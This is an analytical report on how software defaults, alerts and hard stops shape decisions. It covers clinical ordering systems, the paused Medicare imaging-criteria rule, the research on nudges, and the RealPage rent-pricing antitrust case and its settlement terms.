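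That count is probably too high. Physician's Weekly reports that many doctors tried to click past the hard stop several times before realising they couldn't, and each attempt set off another alert. If the average blocked order produced two alerts, the hard stops prevented only about 7,400 tests, though doctors would still have overridden fewer than 2% of the blocks. The soft stops deterred more tests in total, 20,086, because they appeared far more often.

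The clinic says that none of its measures has ever interrupted patient care. The claim comes from the people who run the programme, but it is plausible because a doctor who meets this block already has a result from earlier the same day. The block saved less than $7 per test, which would hardly have justified it if doctors had needed to phone the laboratory for a large share of their orders.

### Testing for *C. difficile*

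*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients who have taken antibiotics. Some people carry it without being ill, and the most sensitive tests can't distinguish carriers from people with an infection. A carrier whose diarrhoea comes from a laxative may therefore test positive and be given antibiotics they don't need. American hospitals also have a financial reason to avoid such tests, because they must report positive results, and high rates of them after the third day of a stay can cost the hospital money.

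The University of North Carolina's medical centre tried a soft alert against inappropriate *C. difficile* testing in 2020, and it had no effect. In May 2022 the centre introduced a hard stop that could be overridden only with approval from a senior physician on its antibiotics team. In *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023) followed the 85 orders that broke the testing guideline over about the next six months. Doctors took 53 of them to the antibiotics team, which approved 33 and refused 20. None of the 20 refused patients later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*, and only one needed a test later in the same stay, with a negative result.

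For the other 32 orders (38%), doctors got approval from someone else or from nobody, so the hard block could evidently be bypassed. A senior medical officer emailed 18 of these doctors to ask why. Three had not known about the approval rule, and two said that their patient had refused the laxative, but nobody had recorded the refusal in the chart. The share of orders that bypassed the team fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth. With about 14 orders a month, that may be a difference of only two or three orders.

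Other hospitals have tried different ways of granting exceptions. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023) covers five Michigan hospitals. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) covers a 652-bed hospital in New York State. An abstract by Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) covers UMass Memorial Medical Center but is indexed under the title of an unrelated paper, *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*.

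| Hospital | How a doctor could still get the test | Testing | Recorded hospital infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | approval from the antibiotics team | 15.5% fewer tests | 21% lower, within the range of chance |
| Michigan | approval from the infection prevention director or a deputy | 28% lower order rate | 58% lower |
| UMass Memorial | approval by instant message, in office hours | 79 tests from 432 alerts | 80 cases, then 58 the next year |
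| New York State | none until the laxative stopped | fewer tests | lower than expected for such a hospital by a wider margin |

The New York hospital, like the one in North Carolina, tried a soft alert first. For six months a physician contacted every doctor who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test, but the infection measure did not change until the hospital introduced the hard stop. This is stronger evidence than Cleveland's because the same hospital used both designs. But it used them one after the other, so other changes over those years could have contributed to the change in the infection measure.

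The fall in recorded infections is weak evidence that fewer patients fell ill. Hospitals count an infection when a test is positive, so they can lower the rate by testing less. In Michigan, the recorded rate fell about twice as much as testing did. Fewer tests alone would not explain this unless the avoided tests were unusually likely to be positive. The later period also began in April 2020, when the pandemic was changing who was in hospital and how staff protected themselves.

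A better test of safety is whether the block led doctors to miss infections. Shallal and colleagues found no patient readmitted with an infection because of a delayed test. Cases that began outside hospital fell by 16%, whereas they might have risen if doctors had been missing infections.

### What the second person adds

The Michigan and UMass results also show why an exception is needed. The Michigan reviewers let 289 orders through, and 26 of the 248 tests that staff carried out were positive. At UMass, 20 of the 79 tests were positive. Some of these patients may only have been carriers, but a block with no exceptions would have delayed diagnosis for those who were ill.

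An approver can judge whether an order is warranted, or merely make it more trouble to place. The North Carolina team turned down nearly two in five requests. Shallal and colleagues describe an earlier scheme at three hospitals in which the microbiology laboratory approved every request and supplied a passcode, so any effect of the approval step came from doctors who decided not to ask. Cleveland's laboratory worked in much the same way, and Procop thought the phone call itself was enough to make many doctors do without the duplicate test.

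An approver who agrees to everything can still be useful when most requests are careless. But when many requests are justified, the hospital needs someone who can tell which ones are, and such people are scarce and don't work all night. UMass therefore switched the block off outside weekday office hours and accepted that some unnecessary tests would go through. The alert also linked to the chat group where the approvers answered.

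### Reviews and workarounds

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) systematically reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement in what the alert targeted, and half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit.

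Only four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft one. The hard stop did better in three, including the duplicate-test study. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, and both kinds of alert improved renewal by about the same amount. None of the four compared how often the two designs harmed patients. The later *C. difficile* studies haven't filled that gap, because the hospitals that used both designs compared infections and testing instead.

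Bell and colleagues, whose 2025 review of prescribing alerts found mostly benefits, single out the Philadelphia trial as an exception.

Ten studies in the Powers review asked how users felt about the hard stops, and three found poor acceptance and workarounds. In one, doctors had to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Documentation didn't increase, and users said they had stopped using the template. In another, doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment the fastest way they could, even when the resulting record was wrong or contradicted itself. In the third, researchers suspected but did not confirm that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block.

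These reports are too few to show how common workarounds are, but they do suggest that a block works better when it requires an action than when it requires information. A hospital can see whether a blood test was done, but it can't easily see whether a doctor answered a compulsory question truthfully. Blocks that depend on what the user enters, such as the one in Philadelphia with the *Pneumocystis* exception, have the same weakness, although seven uses of the exception in six months hardly suggest abuse.

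### A national rule for scans

The United States tried to apply a similar requirement to a whole class of orders. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 created a programme for CT, MRI, PET and nuclear medicine scans under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Before ordering a scan, clinicians would have to use approved decision software to consult "appropriate use criteria", evidence-based guidelines on which scan, if any, suits the patient (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations*, 2023). A member of staff could do this under the clinician's direction (Noridian, *Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Program for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Services*).

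The rule let the order go through on the screen, but the ordering clinician had to pass details of the consultation to whoever performed the scan, who had to put them on the claim for payment. WEDI's *Claim Reporting For Appropriate Use Criteria For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2019) describes Medicare's plan to refuse payment, starting in January 2021, for claims without those details. A radiology practice could therefore lose its fee because a doctor elsewhere had skipped a step or sent the wrong code.

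The government began with a trial period in January 2020. According to the AMA's *Reporting appropriate use criteria in claims for Medicare patients*, Medicare paid claims during this period whether or not they met the requirements, and the government soon extended it through 2021. In a letter asking for more recent data, NUCC and NUBC (2022), two committees responsible for standard medical claims, cite a government estimate that only 9% to 10% of claims submitted with the consultation data were correct and would have been paid.

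NUCC and NUBC blame a lack of education about the programme. The trial period also gave nobody a financial reason to get the codes right, so accuracy would probably have improved once payment depended on it. But expecting it to rise from one claim in ten to nearly all of them was expecting a lot. The figure also measures only paperwork, so a claim could have failed even if the doctor had consulted the software and followed its advice, because the details went missing on their way to the radiology practice.

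The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, paused the programme from January 2024 and withdrew its regulations. According to the American College of Cardiology, CMS did this because a claims system couldn't enforce the rule, and because of the risk of wrongly denied claims and delayed care. The American College of Radiology had supported the rule, but in a statement carried by The Hertel Report, it acknowledged "significant issues" with processing the claims in real time and the danger that Medicare would wrongly deny them.

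### When a block is defensible

The harm from a block depends on how many of the blocked orders are justified, how many doctors with a justified order give up instead of seeking an exception, and what the patient loses by waiting. Suppose a hospital blocks 1,000 orders, 100 of them justified, and one in ten doctors with a justified order gives up. Ten patients go without a test or treatment they need. The loss is usually small if the order was for a second blood count on the same day, but even one case may be too many if it was for warfarin for a patient at risk of a clot.

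Cleveland's block did well on all three points. Doctors asked for few exceptions, an earlier result was already on the screen, and a phone call was enough to get the test. In Philadelphia, exceptions were few but urgent, and there were delays of up to three days even though the phone call should have taken minutes. A fast exception process helps only if clinicians know it is available and use it.

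*C. difficile* testing falls in between. The North Carolina team approved 33 of the 85 orders, so exceptions were common, but a doctor can often wait a day or two to see whether the diarrhoea stops once the patient is off laxatives. Specialists could also judge each case. So a block can be reasonable even when many exceptions are justified, provided that waiting does little harm and someone competent answers quickly. For a dangerous drug combination that some patients urgently need, a phone call from a pharmacist may be better, because the order can go ahead while the pharmacist and doctor talk.

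The Medicare rule would have been hard to defend on this basis even with working software. It covered every advanced scan in the settings where it applied, questionable or not, and the people who could lose the payment couldn't correct the ordering doctor's omission themselves.

Hospitals also need to look for delays, because a blocked order counts as a success in the log whether or not the patient needed the drug. The Philadelphia researchers found their four cases because the ethics board required monthly checks as a condition of the trial. Routine software changes seldom get that scrutiny. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, information systems staff told Khan and Schnipper that an alert was successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. Their definition did not include unintended consequences or effects on patients.

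## Why do clinicians follow defaults yet dismiss alerts?

A doctor who leaves the default 20 tablets in the quantity field and a doctor who clicks away an interaction warning are both doing what takes the least effort. A hospital can therefore influence doctors more easily with a default than with an alert, which takes extra work to heed.

### When a doctor changes the number

On this account, a user changes a default only if the expected loss from keeping it outweighs the effort of changing it, which includes noticing the field, working out a better number, and typing it.

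The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose changing the quantity bothers a doctor as much as losing six seconds, and each tablet above or below the number she would have chosen bothers her as much as losing one second. She then keeps any default within five tablets of that number, and otherwise types her own. Suppose also that a quarter of orders come from doctors who would choose 10 tablets without a default, and a quarter each from doctors who would choose 15, 20 and 30.

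| Default | Would choose 10 | Would choose 15 | Would choose 20 | Would choose 30 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 17.5 |
| blank | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 18.75 |

Cutting the default from 20 to 10 lowers the average order by 2.5 tablets, or 0.25 for each tablet cut from the default. The whole reduction comes from doctors who wanted 15, and the largest orders don't change. Removing a default of 20 lowers the average, but removing a default of 15 doesn't change it, which is roughly what Zwank and colleagues found.

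Other figures would give a different ratio, so the match with the ratios of 0.25 to 0.29 in the before-and-after opioid studies is no evidence for the account. A proper test would measure what each doctor prescribes when the field is blank, use that to predict the effect of a new default, and then introduce the default to check the prediction.

The loss in this condition includes only what the doctor takes into account. Leftover tablets may harm someone else in the household months later, and the doctor will probably never hear about it. Doctors may therefore leave a bad default in place even when the harm far outweighs the few seconds it would take to correct it.

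### When a doctor reads the warning

A doctor reads an alert only if the chance that it matters, multiplied by the harm reading it would prevent, outweighs the time it takes to read. Suppose, again for illustration, that reading takes ten seconds, that ignoring a relevant alert injures one patient in 20, and that the doctor would spend an hour to prevent one injury. Reading a relevant alert is then worth three minutes of her time. If 10 alerts in 100 are relevant, the average alert is worth 18 seconds, so she reads it. If only 5 in 100 are relevant, the average alert is worth nine seconds, so she closes it unread, even though the relevant alerts are just as serious.

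But an hour is little time to give up to prevent an injury. If a doctor would give up an eight-hour day, reading alerts is worth her time even when only one in 100 is relevant. In the Seoul emergency department, about 7% of the sampled alerts were relevant, and doctors overrode more than half of those. Few doctors can care so little about their patients, so the condition must be missing a factor.

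Doctors may dismiss alerts because reading them often tells them nothing new, as with most of the painkillers in the Yale kidney trial. They may also underestimate how often alerts matter. And they probably follow a rule of thumb formed over thousands of alerts rather than weighing each one separately.

Doctors may dismiss good alerts that appear among poor ones because they can't know whether an alert matters until they have read it, so they have to judge by how often similar alerts have mattered. That may partly explain why acceptance in Boston fell even for drug pairs that had set off alerts in the old system, though the new software also presented its alerts differently.

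A doctor may read an alert and still not follow it, because her own order is the default and changing it means searching for another drug.

### Reversing which outcome needs no action

If effort matters this much, clinicians should behave very differently when a hospital reverses the default. Two randomised trials come close to testing this. In Tennessee, patients were about five times as likely to complete a palliative care visit when the referral went ahead by default. In Philadelphia, clinicians dropped the drug about four times as often when the software blocked the order.

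Both trials changed more than effort, so the nurse's phone calls and the wording of the pop-up may have contributed to the results. Still, the differences are much larger than those from any of the trials that added a message without changing effort.

Effort can't explain everything. The peer comparison emails in the antibiotic trial made no prescription harder to write, yet they reduced inappropriate prescribing.

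### Advice, anchoring, habit and distrust

People may keep a default because they take it as advice from someone who knows better. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) ruled out this explanation by assigning defaults through an open lottery in an experiment with 949 employees in Afghanistan. Unless employees asked for something else, their employer paid either 0% or 5% of their salary into a savings account. Two months later, those with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. A 50% employer match on savings had about the same effect.

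The employees could see that the rate came from a lottery, and only six of 472 actively chose 5%. Most of those who opted in chose the maximum, 10%. Changing the rate took only a phone call or a text message to the personnel department. Text message reminders didn't get people to switch. The only intervention that did was a financial consultation, and the part most associated with switching showed employees how much they would save at different rates. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles were the mental effort of choosing a rate and the temptation to put it off.

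The second obstacle probably matters less in a clinic, because a doctor with a patient waiting can't put off the prescription until next month. The mental work carries over to the clinic better. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments on decision time. Defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or no advantage when they had longer. That fits doctors in a hurry, though people short of time might also rely more on whatever looks like advice.

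*When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, found larger effects for defaults rated as looking more like a recommendation or the status quo, but not for those rated as easier to keep than to change. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the two trained coders worked from descriptions of the studies, and few of those studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, where people who didn't want to be organ donors once only had to tick a box but later needed a notarised statement.

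Clinical defaults probably also work partly because prescribers take them as advice. In the Bay Area trial, the default number kept changing, so prescribers had little reason to see it as the hospital's considered view. They followed it less closely than prescribers did in hospitals that changed the number once and kept it. Advice could explain the difference, but so could the weaker before-and-after design of the other studies.

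If advice were the main reason defaults work, however, alerts should work at least as well, because they state the advice in words. Lost trust in whoever wrote the rule may be one reason acceptance recovered so little in Boston, but Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which distrust weakened defaults too, so distrust alone can't explain why doctors keep defaults and dismiss alerts. A hospital could measure the effect of distrust by showing the same warning under a vendor's name and under the names of its own specialists.

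Anchoring is a different process, in which a number on the screen pulls people's judgement towards it even if they type their own. Anchoring alone should move typed quantities closer to the default. If people accept defaults to save effort, more orders should be for exactly the default quantity. That happened in the two emergency departments that replaced a blank field with a default of 10, although some anchoring could have occurred as well.

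Habit may partly explain why the junior surgical staff in Memphis kept to about 20 tablets after the default was removed, since any other number took no longer to type. The default in the Afghan experiment also had a lasting effect. After six months, the researchers ended the employer contributions and asked everyone to decide again, and participation was 25% higher among those whose default had been 5%.

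The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit. Clinicians in New York did not become less responsive to a new reminder over time, but those in Philadelphia overrode most of the warfarin and painkiller alerts even though these rarely appeared, perhaps because they habitually closed pop-ups of any kind.

### Are default effects an artefact of publication?

In a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues of 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, people were 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Effects were positive and significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten and significantly negative in two.

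The 27-point effect in the meta-analysis is much larger than the 7.6 points in the Bronx opioid trial, partly because the comparisons differ. Most of the meta-analysis's datasets concern a yes-or-no choice, which a default settles for anyone who does nothing. The Bronx default replaced one number with another or filled in a blank, and the meta-analysis excludes comparisons with an active choice. The Tennessee referrals are a closer match to the meta-analysis.

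Some researchers doubt the whole literature on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Journals prefer positive results, so published studies may exaggerate effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other corrections and found averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

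The evidence for defaults is stronger than for most nudges. Szaszi and colleagues are pessimistic about nudges in general but make an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Maier and colleagues lowered the estimated effect of changes to the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12. The range, from 0 to 0.43, is too wide to settle whether there is an effect. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

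Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for publication bias. One test suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warn that their checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) suggest in *Meaningless Means #1* that researchers may not bother to study defaults because everyone already expects them to work, which could plausibly explain why such studies would be missing.

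Simmons and colleagues object more broadly that an average over unlike nudges is meaningless. The largest effect in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when staff served them more. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post, disputes the corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, and the correction models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so they imply many unpublished negative results. Without that assumption, nudges might mostly have small positive effects and occasionally large ones. The post puts the average of the positive effects at 0.37 (0.14 to 0.60), but this excludes the negative ones, so a hospital can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge.

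Other evidence gives less reason for optimism about nudges. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction. The researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges published in academic journals with all 126 trials by two units that run nudges in practice. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units' trials. The comparison excluded changes of default, so it is stronger evidence about reminders and messages, which are closer to alerts.

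*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* supports the same distinction. Interventions that changed the effort an action required had an average effect of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for those that targeted people's attention. Only 13 interventions were in the attention group, and results varied very widely within both groups.

Results vary just as much across studies of clinicians. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a review of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about the treatment they want, found that the odds of such a conversation were on average 4.17 times as high with a nudge. In a new setting, they could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 46.74 times as high, and the reviewers rated none of the 16 randomised trials as being at low risk of bias. The Bronx, Bay Area and Tennessee trials are better evidence of how defaults affect doctors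 than any of these averages, but a hospital can't use them to predict how large the effect of its own default will be.

### Six predictions for other software

If effort and attention explain the clinical findings, similar patterns should appear wherever software fills in a value or pauses for approval. The clinical evidence supports some of these predictions much more strongly than others.

1. The outcome that needs no action will dominate. Support is strong, from the Tennessee and Philadelphia trials, override counts in many hospitals and the general studies of defaults. The prediction should fail when the default is costly to the user and easy to see. Research Live's *Defaults are not always the silver bullet* describes a trial that set employees' pension contributions at 12% of pay, and 60% of them moved to a lower rate.

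2. Moving a default will shift choices only part of the way, mostly among users who were already close to it. Randomised trials support the first half well. Outside medicine, *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* found that lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen temperature by 0.38°C on average. A cut of 1°C also worked better than a cut of 2°C, and people who often adjusted their thermostats responded less. At a Swedish university, according to Decision Science News' *Measuring the Benefits of Changing Default Printer Settings*, about a third of printing followed the default when it changed to two-sided. The claim about users close to the default relies mostly on before-and-after studies of opioids.

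3. Attention to each prompt will fall as prompts multiply and as real problems among them become rarer. Support is moderate. The New York and Boston studies both point this way, but they weren't randomised, and they can't separate the effect of many prompts from the effect of few real problems.

4. Reasons that nobody reads will turn into stock phrases and change few decisions. The evidence for stock phrases is strong, mainly from the menu choices in Riyadh. The evidence that they change little is weaker, because the warfarin and painkiller trial found no effect but couldn't exclude a modest one.

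5. Reasons that someone else will read will move decisions towards the stated norm. This prediction has the most uncertain support, because the trials that found an effect compared the request with no alert at all, and the opioid trial, which came closest to isolating the request, was inconclusive. If the effect is real, it should be largest where users can easily do without the thing they asked for, and it should shrink once the request stops.

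6. Blocks will secure compliance and move the harm to the exceptions. The first half has strong support from the Philadelphia trial and from hospitals that went from dismissible alerts to blocks. The second half relies on a few cases, chiefly the four Philadelphia patients. The harm should be greatest where many of the blocked actions were justified and approval is slow, and users there should also find ways round the block.

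## Do the clinical findings hold for pricing software?

Landlords can buy software that recommends a rent for each type of apartment. RealPage is the largest provider for ordinary American apartment buildings, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). In August 2024 the department and several states sued RealPage under antitrust law, alleging that competing landlords were sharing confidential data through the software and aligning their rents. To make that case, they had to describe what happened when a property manager disagreed with a recommended price, and we can compare that with what happens when clinicians disagree with their software.

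RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting anything. Its lawyer, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, denied wrongdoing. The plaintiffs chose which internal documents to quote, and their account was never tested at trial, so the claims below about the software's design before the settlement are allegations.

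### How the parts correspond

The plaintiffs' amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), concentrates on two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar. Every night the software recommended a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. The recommendation was based on how the leases signed so far compared with the software's forecast and on what competing buildings were charging. Every morning the property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one.

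A recommendation waiting for the manager resembles a prescription that the software has filled in but the doctor has not signed. If nobody responded, yesterday's rent presumably stayed, though the complaint is not explicit about this. With auto-accept switched on, the software applied any recommendation within set limits without requiring approval. The recommended rent was then a true default, like the palliative care referrals in Tennessee.

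| Prescribing software | RealPage's software, as alleged |
|---|---|
| Quantity that stands unless changed | Recommended rent with auto-accept on |
| Draft order awaiting a signature | Recommended rent awaiting the manager's approval |
| Override of an alert | Keeping yesterday's rent or entering another |
| Override reason | A written "specific business commentary" |
| Colleague who can read the reason | Pricing adviser who can object to it |
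| Hard stop | Price held while the adviser contacts the manager's superior |

The clinical findings fit RealPage's pricing software poorly in one respect, because the quick response to an interaction alert is to reject it, while the quick response at RealPage was to accept the recommendation. A manager could accept every recommendation at once, but she had to reject them one floor plan at a time and write a comment for each. Keeping yesterday's rent also counted as a rejection, so it took more work than accepting a new one. One client complained to RealPage that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

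### Predictions 1 and 2: what the defaults did

Prediction 1 was that the outcome needing no action would dominate. RealPage seems to have believed this. Its guidance for new clients was to confirm that auto-accept was on, and an internal training session described the aim as clients "willing to let auto accept run with very wide parameters". If a landlord refused, advisers were trained to propose turning it on with limits of 0%, at which it never accepts a price change. Once it was on, the adviser only had to persuade the client to widen the limits.

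The complaint's acceptance figures are better evidence of whether the design works than the company's faith in it. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords nationally accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Clinicians in many hospitals accept about one interaction alert in ten. This difference is what one would expect if people tend to choose the easier option, since accepting was easier than overriding for landlords but harder for clinicians.

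But the average covers landlords with and without auto-accept. If half of them used it, an average of 45% could mean that those with auto-accept took 80% of recommendations and the others 10%, or that both groups took 45%. Only the first case would show that the default had an effect, and the complaint doesn't separate the groups.

The plaintiffs argue that the 1% definition understates RealPage's influence, because nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. This argument is weaker than it seems, because rents seldom change much overnight. If the software recommended raising a rent from $1,500 to $1,530 and a manager refused, the rent would still be within 2% of the recommendation. Both wider definitions would count her as influenced, even though she had left the rent unchanged. A manager who ignored the software altogether might also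 be within 5% on most days, until the two prices drifted apart.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about what happened after the manager's decision. The software turned the floor-plan rent into a price for each apartment and each length of lease, and those adjustments drew on competitors' data even if the manager had rejected every recommendation. For example, it could raise the price of a twelve-month lease if too many leases were due to end together a year later. So a manager who typed her own number overrode only part of the price. A hospital would have a similar problem if its software adjusted the dose after the doctor had corrected it.

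Prediction 2 was that moving a default shifts choices only part of the way, mostly among users who were already close to it. The relevant default here is the pair of limits that came with auto-accept, which capped changes at 3% in a day and 8% in a week. If the software kept recommending increases at the weekly limit, a rent of $1,500 could pass $2,040 after four weeks without anyone approving a change. The software would be very unlikely to recommend such a run, but the limits alone would have done little to prevent it.

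Landlords could change the limits, switch the feature off or choose partial auto-accept. With a 4% limit and a recommended rise of 5%, partial auto-accept raised the rent by 4%. Testing prediction 2 would require knowing how many landlords kept the 3% and 8% limits and what the rest chose, but the complaint gives neither. Some landlords may have looked to competitors for the numbers. In its announcement of the claims against six large landlords, the Justice Department alleges that a director at Greystar, one of the six, gave its standard auto-accept parameters to a counterpart at Willow Bridge who asked for them.

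### Predictions 3 to 6: attention, reasons and blocks

The RealPage case does not directly test Prediction 3, that attention to each prompt falls as the number of prompts grows. Managers were asked to review every floor plan by 9:30 each morning, so fatigue is plausible, but the complaint does not record how long they spent on the reviews.

If the property managers had alert fatigue, it would have had the opposite effect from the one seen in doctors. People who have stopped reading do whatever is quickest. A doctor closes the alert and goes ahead with her own order, while a property manager accepts all the recommendations at once and charges the software's rent. A hospital looks for alert fatigue in a high override rate, but a landlord would have to look for it in a high acceptance rate, which the vendor would probably report as a success.

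Prediction 4 was that reasons turn into stock phrases when nobody reads them. The RealPage case can't test this because someone read the managers' reasons. The complaint also quotes none of the managers' comments, so nobody can compare their quality with that of the reasons prescribers typed in Riyadh.

The design is more relevant to prediction 5, that reasons which someone else reads will move decisions towards the stated norm. RealPage told managers that a comment had to rest on something the model couldn't take into account, such as renovations in the building, and not just on a preference for another price. Managers knew that the comment would go to a pricing adviser, who was usually a RealPage employee but sometimes a member of the landlord's staff certified by RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who typically supervised the manager who had written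 the comment.

A manager's reason for rejecting a price recommendation was much more exposed than any accountable justification in the clinical trials. In those trials, a colleague might one day come across the reason in a patient's chart. Here, someone read it within about an hour and could take it to the manager's boss. If being read changes decisions at all, it should have done so here. However, a manager who rejected a recommendation also lost the bulk option and had to write something, so the effect of being read is hard to separate from the effect of the extra work. The complaint also doesn't compare landlords who faced these requirements with landlords who didn't. The antibiotic trial had the same difficulty separating effects, but it did have a control group.

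Escalation was also the nearest thing to a hard stop, the subject of prediction 6. According to a client training session quoted in the complaint, when a manager wanted to cut a rent that the software proposed to raise, the adviser would "stop the process" and contact the manager's superiors. The presenter called this part of a system of "checks and balances", and the client agreed that it kept managers from acting on emotion.

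Prediction 6 was that blocks secure compliance but shift the harm to cases that warrant an exception. Here, an exception would be a manager with a good reason to lower the rent, such as prospective tenants telling her about a fault that the data didn't show. The complaint doesn't include how many disputes went to a superior, how long they took or who won, so the prediction can't be tested directly here.

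### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department announced the settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to court approval. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the settlement binds only the department and RealPage, and North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage has argued the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and that a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument.

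The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the terms RealPage accepted. It defines auto-accept as a feature that, once enabled by a user, automatically accepts or implements a recommended price within set parameters, including a maximum increase or decrease in rent. RealPage may not offer any such feature "that does not require a licensee or user to individually set parameters". RealPage had 180 days to comply, starting from an interim court order that bound it to the terms while the judge considered them.

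Auto-accept therefore remains legal, but RealPage must stop supplying the 3% and 8% itself. In the terms of the clinical studies, the judgment removes a default and requires an active choice.

The department explains this term in two ways that don't quite agree. Early in its impact statement, it says the landlord must set the limits individually. Later, it says the feature only has to be "able to be configured individually". The second reading would change nothing, since landlords could already adjust the limits before the lawsuit. The text of the judgment supports the first reading.

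As with blank opioid quantities, the effect is likely to depend on how far the old default was from what people would have chosen themselves. Some landlords will probably enter 3% and 8% from habit, like the Memphis prescribers who went on typing 20. Others will probably use whatever a RealPage adviser suggests, since advisers may still discuss software settings with individual clients if they rely only on public data or the client's own. The term on auto-accept sets no upper limit on the parameters, so a landlord who sets very wide ones delegates the price as completely as before, although the landlord now has to choose them.

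The judgment goes further on overrides. RealPage may not offer a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject a recommendation. A compulsory comment that goes to a RealPage adviser, who may then complain to the user's boss, would be hard to reconcile with that. It is less clear whether the ban covers the bulk acceptance button, which the judgment doesn't mention. The button makes accepting much faster without making rejecting slower, but the effort explanation of defaults depends on how much easier accepting is than rejecting.

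The same paragraph lets a landlord keep records in the software of why its staff rejected recommendations. The landlord can therefore still require its property managers to give reasons. The accountability described in prediction 5 could survive, with the landlord, rather than the vendor, reading those reasons.

RealPage also may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept them. A separate settlement with LivCor, one of the landlords in the case, is narrower on this point. Under the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), LivCor may not use outside software in the nine states concerned that requires or financially rewards accepting recommended rents. The judgment doesn't cover ordinary friction, such as a required comment. LivCor denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $7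 million, and the court entered the judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

RealPage's customers can now be compared before and after the default limits disappeared. If they accept fewer recommendations now, that would be the first direct evidence from this case of how much the limits mattered. A drop would be hard to interpret, though, because the judgment also changed the recommendations. RealPage generally has to stop using competitors' confidential data when it generates a price, and any built-in limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords might accept more or fewer recommendations because the new ones are better or worse. A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

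### When people set the price themselves

The RealPage documents don't show what managers do when rejecting a recommendation is easy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment that does, though its participants were not property managers. They set prices against each other over many rounds. In one version, an algorithm recommended either a high price of 4 or a low price of 1, and the participant decided what price to set.

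The low price was a punishment. The algorithm kept recommending it until both players charged 1 in the same round, then went back to recommending 4. Participants often charged something else, and they went below the recommendation more often than above it. This prolonged the punishments and put more downward pressure on prices.

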